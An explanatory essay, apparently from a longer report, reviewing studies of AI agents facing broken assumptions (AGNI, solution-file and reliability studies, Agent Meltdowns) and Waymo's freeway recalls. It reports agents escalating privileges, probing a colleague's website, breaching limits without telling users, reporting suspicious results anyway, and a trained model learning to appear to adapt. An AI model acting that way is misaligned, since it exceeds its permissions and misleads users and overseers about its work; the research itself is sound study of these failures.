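3. GPT-5.5 designs a change that makes one of these assumptions false. It builds the altered environment and writes a new solution for it.
4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions in the altered environment. It keeps the change only if the old solution fails and the new one passes.
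5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, with no warning of the change. At least one attempt has to succeed, and AGNI rejects the change if any attempt cheats the grader or succeeds without adapting.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a folder called /workspace. A successful run saves its output there, although the instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent can write to it. AGNI makes the folder read-only, so the command that worked before fails, and repeating it will not help. The agent has to recognise that something is wrong, find out that the folder is read-only and change its approach, for example by restoring write access. It then has to finish the original job.

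Some changes produce no error message. One task asks the agent to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that its zero counts looked suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway. In one of its runs, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. This case resembles the Austin crash more than the read-only folder does, because no error message shows that the plan has failed.

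### How much success the agents lost

Singh and colleagues made 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three existing collections, and ran seven models five times on each task. Average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones in Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% in TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% in Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5's success rate fell by 22.5, 21.5 and 9.1 percentage points, respectively.

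The table shows the Endless Terminals results. Its last column gives the share of runs on altered tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach at least once.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap | Runs with a repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
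| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

Success on the original tasks was a poor guide to success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but scored more than 12 points below both afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places. A company that chose between these models by their ordinary scores could easily pick the one that copes worse with a change. This supports the view of Lehman and colleagues that developers learn little about unforeseen situations from tests on foreseen ones.

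A gap in percentage points can mislead when a model starts from a low score. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points and Kimi-2.6 lost 12.4, but Mistral-Large-3 started at only 21.1%, so it lost about two-thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth.

The test also provides little evidence of how often an ordinary software update would stop an agent, because AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a working solution. When Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible the changes were, it gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5. GPT-5.5's large part in the design could bias the comparison against it, because AGNI aims its changes at GPT-5.5's usual methods, or in its favor, because AGNI drops any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solves.

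The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra. Its skill at learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 may or may not carry over to familiar work when one assumption fails.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with a sentence in the instruction that announced the change but gave no advice on handling it. They then calculated how much of the lost success came back:

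recovery = (success with the announcement − success without it) / adaptation gap

If a model scores 90% on the original tasks, 60% on the altered ones and 81% when the change is announced, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points it lost, or 70%. On Endless Terminals, the average recovery was 71.7%, and individual models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. So the agents mostly had the skills to do the altered tasks, and lost points because they had to discover the change for themselves. The rest of the gap remained even when they knew about the change, which suggests that some altered tasks were harder.

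This result supports the engineering view. A company that moves a database or updates a tool usually knows it has done so and can easily tell its agents. But it can't warn them about a change that nobody at the company knows about.

Runs on Endless Terminals suggest that weaker agents notice a change about as often as stronger ones but are worse at diagnosing it and revising their plans. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs on altered tasks and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its plan in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. After repeating a failed approach, Grok-4.20 had a 45% chance of repeating it again at the next step, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

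The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning, and it had the smallest gap. Reasoning often helps an agent adapt, as supporters of broad training expect. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 41.5% on altered tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. More reasoning is not always better, though, as Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about 4 points at high effort.

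Diagnosis seems to matter more here than it did in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, where better ways to characterise a novelty did not significantly improve adaptation. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, and 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64% and 20%. But part of the difference may come from the tasks, because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to work around.

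#### Helpful surprises

An agent has to respond to an error message in some way, but it can ignore other surprises without any immediate penalty. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put a complete solution in the agent's environment, usually as a file named solution.sh, and recorded whether the agent came across it and whether it then opened, ran or otherwise used it.

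On Terminal-Bench, the three main models came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. The difference was greatest on AppWorld, where agents handle everyday digital tasks such as email and calendars. One of the commands listed there was described as returning the complete solution. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

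The agents probably did not ignore the solution file because using it looked like cheating, which would have been a good reason to leave it alone. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning from cases where they saw the solution but did not use it. The model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agents' reasoning did not mention the solution at all in more than 96% of these cases. Training could still have given the agents a habit of avoiding such files that never appears in their written reasoning.

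The agents could use the information when prompted. In the basic Terminal-Bench test, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when the agent was reminded, as the file appeared, to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when it was told directly to run the file. Agents with a special tool for editing files completed more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing and looked around less.

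*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper from November, argues more generally that current agents explore by trying varied actions from a fixed repertoire, whereas a curious agent would keep a model of its surroundings and improve it with each observation. The description of current agents fits gpt-oss-120b well but Astra less well, since Astra checked its own predictions in the maze game. Engländer and colleagues tested much weaker models than Astra, so their exact percentages are probably out of date for the best agents.

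### Can training close the gap?

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks in several ways. The basic method was a form of reinforcement learning. Half of the tasks could be ordinary or altered. The table shows the model's success rates on Endless Terminals tasks it had not trained on. The last column is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on original ones.

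| Training | Original | Altered | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
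| The same pairs, with a label for the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training raised the model's success on both the original and the altered tasks. The gap between the two widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model still succeeded a fifth as often on altered tasks as on the originals. Training therefore made it better at the tasks but no better or worse at coping with a change, so the wider gap does not confirm Lehman and colleagues' claim that training on foreseen situations makes a system more brittle.

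Training on altered tasks raised success on new altered tasks from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%, and barely reduced success on the original ones. Requiring the model to label each command as meant to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify helped further. These results are the study's strongest evidence for the view that broader training will be enough, because the particular changes in the test were new to the model.

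The model that also learned to predict the terminal's output did nearly as well on altered tasks, at 26.3%, without training on any. An agent that predicts what its commands will do can compare that prediction with the actual result, as Langley's monitoring component does. That could explain the improvement, but the model also became much better at the tasks in general.

Lehman and colleagues could object that AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, so this is still anticipate-and-train, only with more imaginative changes. The results on TB-Lite, a different collection, give this objection some support, since training on altered tasks raised success on new altered tasks only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that using language models to build and judge the tests may introduce biases, and that cost limited them to a few models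 and training methods.

Attempts to reward adaptation directly went less well. Singh and colleagues gave the model extra credit for trying new fixes after diagnosing a failure. It then responded to a failure with a diagnosis or revision 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks dropped from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had apparently learned to appear to adapt. Two other reward schemes gave gains of less than one point.

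Engländer and colleagues also failed to train agents to use what they found. They tried examples that began with curious exploration, examples in which files disappeared and came back, and examples of recovery from a bad state. None of these made agents use planted solutions more often. Their training was supervised, meaning that the model imitated recorded runs, whereas the successful method let the model practise on tasks that it could finish only by adapting. That difference may explain why the results differed, though nobody has tested both methods on the same problem.

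### Reliability when conditions stay nearly the same

AGNI's changes are deliberately awkward. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked how dependable agents are under milder conditions. The team is at Princeton and includes Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*. They released a first version in February and a corrected one later in the year. They divide reliability into four parts:

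- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, the format of the data changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

They measured these with 12 metrics. One of them, outcome consistency, uses p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task:

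outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

With five runs per task, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. Robustness is a simpler ratio, with a cap of 1:

robustness = success rate under the altered conditions / normal success rate

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser's team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

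They conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of new models, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

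#### What the scores measure

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. As of 25 November 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it was well behind the latest releases. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability (an average of consistency, predictability and robustness) ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

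These ranges exaggerate the lag, because almost every agent scores above 0.84 on robustness, which leaves the average little room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. Between the least and the most reliable agent, the failure rate drops by about 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%. The shortfall in reliability drops by about 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, so reliability still lags, but not dramatically.

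Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of capability, but their formulas only partly support this. The predictability score is based on the squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, so an agent that is always completely confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the top and bottom agents on the tracker. In contrast, an agent that fails every time scores well on outcome consistency, and the least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-best outcome consistency score.

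Agents that succeed almost every time must also be consistent. One that succeeds in 99% of runs on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96. But at lower accuracy, equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency. One agent with 80% accuracy might always solve the same four-fifths of its tasks and score 1, while another might solve every task four times out of five and score 0.36. A manager can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but the second might fail any task.

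The corrections to the study also show how hard such measurements are. The original consistency formula gave 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA tasks, in one case through a file in a folder they could read and in others through copies on public websites. The Princeton team has since fixed these problems and says that the general trend still holds. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

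Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores are higher than AGNI's. When they renamed fields or changed date formats, agents kept between 82% and 100% of their normal success rate. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 kept 77% on Endless Terminals, and the average for all seven models was about 63%. The most likely reason is that a new date format rarely breaks an agent's plan, while AGNI's changes are chosen to break it. Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random 20% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is less than 1%, so an agent can get past most of them by retrying. Retrying is usually the wrong response to an altered AGNI task, so an agent can do very well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

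### When adapting goes too far

An agent that restores write access to a read-only folder passes AGNI's test, even though somebody may have made the folder read-only for a reason. Singh and colleagues check that an agent completes the original task without cheating, but acknowledge that a successful strategy could still be harmful or violate operational limits. AGNI therefore does not measure the fourth step of coping with novelty, which is keeping to the goal and limits while improvising.

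*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a deleted web page or a refusal of permission, when nobody is trying to trick them. Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 64.9% included at least one action that the researchers rated as a medium or serious breach of security, privacy or similar limits. The agents did not report half of these to the user. More thinking effort did not make such behaviour rarer.

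A small obstacle can escalate, as happened in one trial run. A researcher asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a colleague's website, but the file did not exist. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site, then found the colleague's public code collection and read every text file in it. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

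The 64.9% figure depends on which workarounds one considers acceptable. A user who asks for a missing file may be glad if the agent searches other folders for it. In one test, the agent lacked permission to read a file but could take administrator rights without a password. Some users would want it to use those rights to finish the job. Language models made most of the severity judgements, although people had reviewed the categories.

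The software around the model, called a harness, made a large difference. In the test with the unreadable file, GPT-5 raised its own privileges in 14 of 18 runs with Magentic-One, but in only 1 of 18 with Claw Code. This supports the engineering view, because developers can choose a harness and restrict permissions without waiting for a better model.

Engländer and colleagues want agents to explore more, but Jha and colleagues found that exploration after an error went together with unsafe behaviour. A developer who rewards only task completion could make agents more likely to get round both real obstacles and deliberate barriers, since the same persistence helps with each. A test that distinguishes the two would need some altered tasks with no permitted solution, where the agent should stop and report the problem. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, with forbidden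 areas that an agent should leave alone.

### Longer runs

Each AGNI task contains one change and allows an agent at most 32 turns. Singh and colleagues caution that their results do not show how agents would cope with several changes, very long tasks or open-ended deployment. An agent that ran a small shop for a year would face all three. A supplier might change its order form, a payment service might drop an old way of logging in, and a popular product might go out of stock. GPT-5.5 kept 77% of its success on Endless Terminals. If the shop agent had a 77% chance of getting past each change, it would get past five in a row about 27% of the time. In practice it might do better, because a shop can survive a late order and the agent could try again the next day.

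But long runs can also fail in a way that short tests rarely show. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes agents that start out coherent but mistaken, then repeat themselves, contradict themselves and invent the output of their tools. It calls this a meltdown, a word Jha and colleagues use instead for unsafe behaviour after an error. The paper proposes detecting meltdowns by tracking the entropy, or variety, of the agent's recent tool calls. For the last eight calls, entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all used the same tool to 3 bits if each used a different one.

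Calculating this figure doesn't require understanding the task, so a monitor can easily use it to decide when to call a person. But the monitor would probably miss an agent that stays coherent while acting on a false assumption, like the one that reported zero errors in log files full of them.

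## What robotaxis show about rare situations

Most evidence on how software agents handle a broken assumption comes from tests, but robotaxis have a public record. Waymo's cars make over half a million trips a week, NHTSA publishes the company's recall filings, and its engineers change the software after each kind of failure. If Hogan is right that developers can solve surprises one recall at a time, each repair should end one kind of failure, and new kinds should become rarer as the fleet gains experience.

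### The crash record

The best evidence for this is the crash rate. Waymo claims that its cars, when driving with nobody behind the wheel, have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

To make such a comparison, an analyst divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with a human rate. People crash at different rates on rural highways and in central San Francisco, so the human rate has to come from similar roads. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. This underreporting distorts comparisons of minor crashes more than comparisons of serious injuries. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*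 (2026), Waymo calls its human benchmarks statistically comparable, but the company is assessing its own product.

Outside evidence supports part of the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road. The falling rate shows that the cars are improving, but not how they compare with human drivers.

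Raw crash totals are less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California between January and 19 November. Because these totals aren't adjusted for miles driven, they mostly reflect Waymo's share of the state's driverless traffic.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. But he says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that a car can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context." The best-documented example is Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes.

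### Four attempts to fix one fault

For years, companies in the industry expected freeways to be easier than city streets, since they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes this observation from the journalist Andrew Hawkins. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, has described freeway driving as very easy to learn and very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

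Waymo's cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Wilkins describes the autumn incidents in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), drawing on a second filing that Rivers also uses.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix (six events) | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures |
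| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area (seven cars) | Paused freeway driving, then installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes (eight incidents) | Tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Entered lanes closed with cones (three cars) | Stopped driverless freeway service nationwide |

#### April and May

The roadworks in Phoenix had been planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, which included better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. A month later, the cars in the Bay Area made a different mistake. They were on an open freeway and drove between cones into the closed lane beside them, rather than passing a sign at the foot of a ramp as in Phoenix. Any improvement in the cars or their operators after Phoenix did not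 prevent this.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He told his fiancée they were going to die in it. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The second fault differs from the first because the software may have detected the lane closure but treated it as the lesser problem.

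#### The June repair

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo finished installing the new software on 29 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks and allow more remote help for a car that had entered a construction zone.

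This repair was fairly thorough because it dealt with both causes and, by slowing the car, gave some protection even when recognition came late. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The published accounts of the second recall list no incursion between this return and 1 October, then eight in just over five weeks. The new software may have prevented most incursions, or the cars may have met few closed lanes over the summer, since freeway service returned gradually and did not reach Austin until September. We would need to know how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly to choose between these explanations.

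#### November

On 6 November, Waymo made a change intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins describes it as a software update and Clubic as an adjustment to where the cars could drive. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

The incident that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stressed most involved three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates it to 5 November. Either there were separate three-car incidents on 5 and 9 November, or one of the dates is wrong. If the Burlingame incident happened on 9 November, it was also the first known failure of the new limits.

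Waymo says that its cars enter closed lanes in "unusual circumstances", in the words of The Straits Times. According to Clubic, the safety engineer Philip Koopman has a more specific theory. He thinks the cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since Waymo switched to end-to-end AI. Such a system learns to drive from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and a familiar object in an unusual context can confuse it.

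If Koopman is right, a fix based on examples of one closure prepares the car for similar closures, but the next crew may space its cones differently. That would be the pattern Lehman and colleagues predict, and it fits the sequence in Phoenix and the Bay Area quite well. But Koopman is inferring the cause from outside the company, and a car that followed written rules could also misread a gap between cones. Supporters of broad training could reply that the cars need more varied examples of closures, which Waymo can now generate from its own mistakes.

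#### Many cars, one mistake

The two sets of filings describe 24 incursions, counting one car per event. Fifteen happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. They probably clustered because cars running the same software met the same roadworks, which would make each of those days a small case of correlated failure.

Clustering makes mistakes easier for the company to contain. If Waymo had noticed the first car's mistake within a few minutes and closed that stretch of road to the others, it could have prevented most of the incursions without improving how the software reads cones. This would be a good use of the engineering view's monitoring and containment, but it would not protect the road crew from the first car.

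### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, the same day as the new limits, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass a group of California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while workers clear debris or a crash ahead.

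The car drove past stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder. It stayed back only after several officers blocked its path with their vehicles.

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first drove into one after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving about with lights flashing probably doesn't want to be passed. He coped by using what he already knew about what police officers tend to want. One driver's recollection doesn't show how people generally behave, but the other drivers on Interstate 280 had stopped too.

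The June repair included a better response to emergency vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA that this response applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is where the earlier response had failed. On Interstate 280, officers were holding back traffic to let others clear debris, so the new response may not have been triggered. A person who learned to give way to police in a construction zone would presumably do the same a mile further on.

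### California's order

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November, for both testing and commercial service, and announced the order six days later. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. The order has no end date, and Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

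California could take such a targeted step because of rules it had adopted in April, which Freedom Bunker says allow the DMV to restrict part of a driverless service. The DMV also noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no software remedy, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

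Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions, in remarks WPXI quotes from *The New York Times*. He also pointed out its commercial cost, since many valuable trips go to airports. Waymo can reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the trip takes longer.

Over seven months, Waymo went from giving its cars better information to changing how they drive, and then to taking them off freeways. Only the last step ensures that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes, and it does so without improving how they handle cones. This supports the argument for restricting the operating domain. But Waymo excluded every freeway to keep its cars out of a few closed lanes, which shows how much a company may have to give up when it cannot draw the boundary more narrowly.

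### School buses and floods

As with closed lanes, a repair for school buses did less than it was supposed to do. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because, it told NHTSA, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In the hand-signal crash in Austin, the car also stopped correctly and then moved too soon.

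All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. These later violations suggest that the repair did not fully work, but they don't prove that it did nothing, because the period after the update was long.

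The flood recall shows a different weakness. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. The car noticed the problem but failed at the third of the five steps of coping with novelty, because it did not revise its plan enough.

Waymo issued the recall after an empty car drove into standing water in San Antonio on 20 April. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its limits for bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In May the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. In November, Land Line named flooding as the latest difficulty for autonomous vehicles in California.

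Repairs may work more often than these cases suggest, because news reports and recall filings focus on failures. A fault that Waymo fixed for good in 2024 would not appear in them, and the falling crash rate suggests that there have been many such faults. But for closed lanes, and probably for school buses, the first repair did not fix every failure, even though engineers knew what kind of situation to look for.

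### When the cars need help

Waymo employs remote workers who advise a car when it cannot interpret a situation. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) discussed this practice after a congressional hearing in February. The car normally has to request help, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may never request it.

Remote help works less well at high speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Hawkins says that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph, when a car may have only fractions of a second to respond. If a remote worker needed five seconds to look at the scene and answer, a car at that speed would travel more than 150 metres. At 15 mph it would travel about 34 metres, and it could usually stop and wait.

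This may be one reason why the same software does better in cities. Clubic similarly argues that braking is often enough to get out of a confusing situation at 15 to 40 km/h, while at about 100 km/h the stopping distance is much longer and a mistake near a road worker is likely to be fatal. Waymo's competence on surface streets may therefore come partly from its cars having time to stop and ask for help, an advantage they don't have on a freeway.

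#### The San Francisco blackout

Remote help can also fail on slow streets when too many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that it had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company says that the blackout caused a sudden rise in these requests, staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. As in the earlier example of the 70 operators, the workload was manageable only while cars got into trouble independently.

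Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A request from one car at a dark junction causes little delay, but when hundreds of cars were caught in the same blackout, the requests caused them to block the road. Repeated tests of a single car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

The obvious fix is to let the cars cross without asking when they know the power is out over a wide area. This should help in the next blackout. It would help less with other events that affect a whole district at once, such as the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, when robotaxis again disrupted traffic, according to CBS News.

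### Moving to new places

Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by Potter's count, or 13 according to WPXI. A company could not expand quickly if it had to teach its cars every street separately, so much of Waymo's ordinary driving evidently carries over from one American city to another. Hawkins notes that the cars also rely on high-definition maps, so they do not manage this unaided.

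The faults also carry over. Cars entered closed lanes in both Arizona and California, and the flood and school-bus recalls covered the whole fleet. When Waymo opened freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September, it used the same software around roadworks its cars had never encountered.

Another country would be a stronger test of general driving ability, because the signs, road markings and traffic officers' gestures all change at once. Clubic reports that Waymo is slowly preparing to launch in Europe. Good results on ordinary streets there would support the view that broader training is enough. They would be weaker evidence that the cars can handle closed lanes, because a car can learn to drive on the left and still misread a row of cones.

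### Two different measures

The recalls are consistent with Waymo's crash figures. None of the 11 autumn incursions involved a collision or an injury, so they don't add to the number of injury crashes. The incursions were also rare. At half a million trips a week, the fleet made nearly 3 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, which works out to about one incursion per 260,000 trips, though only some of those trips used a freeway.

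Some made-up numbers show how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 5 in odd ones, while a robotaxi has 0.15 in ordinary conditions and 20 in odd ones. If 0.1% of miles are odd, the overall rates are:

human rate = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 1.00

robotaxi rate = 0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.17

The robotaxi has 83% fewer injury crashes overall than a human driver, although it is four times as dangerous in odd conditions. Its advantage falls to about 66% if odd conditions make up 1% of miles. On a day when something odd affects the whole city, the advantage could disappear, and this would barely change the yearly average.

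Better ordinary driving can also hide a lack of progress on odd situations. If engineers halved the robotaxi's ordinary crash rate and changed nothing else, its overall rate would fall from 0.17 to about 0.09. The company could truthfully report that its cars had become much safer, even though they would still be as likely as before to drive through a gap in the cones.

Waymo cites its low injury rate, while the DMV acted on hazards that had not yet injured anyone. The crash rate is the better guide for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for an ordinary trip. A road worker would want to know how often Waymo's cars enter a closed lane when they encounter one, a figure Waymo did not give in its June filing.

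## How robots do in homes they have not seen

Unlike a robotaxi, which has to avoid contact, a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on. The best evidence so far that AI systems can learn an unfamiliar world comes from games and computer terminals, and whether that progress carries over to robots with arms is disputed. Homes are a good test because no two have the same layout or contents.

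### From camera images to movements

Many household robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its developers took a model already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it to imitate recorded robot movements.

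If someone tells the model to put away the dishes, it first generates a text instruction for a smaller step, such as "pick up the plate", and then a short sequence of movements for that step. The robot receives a new set of 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second, which set the positions of its arms, grippers and torso and the speed of its wheels.

The movements come from a method called flow matching. During training, the developers blend a demonstrated movement, a, with random noise, ω:

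blend = τa + (1 − τ)ω

τ runs from 0 (pure noise, ω) to 1 (the demonstrated movement, a). The model receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference between a and ω. If a joint's demonstrated angle was 40° and the noise was 10°, the difference is 30°, so ten steps of 3° lead from the noise to the movement. When the robot is in use there is no demonstration, so the model starts from noise and takes ten such steps in the directions it predicts. This helps when there are two good ways round a glass, because a model that predicted the average movement might steer between them and hit the glass.

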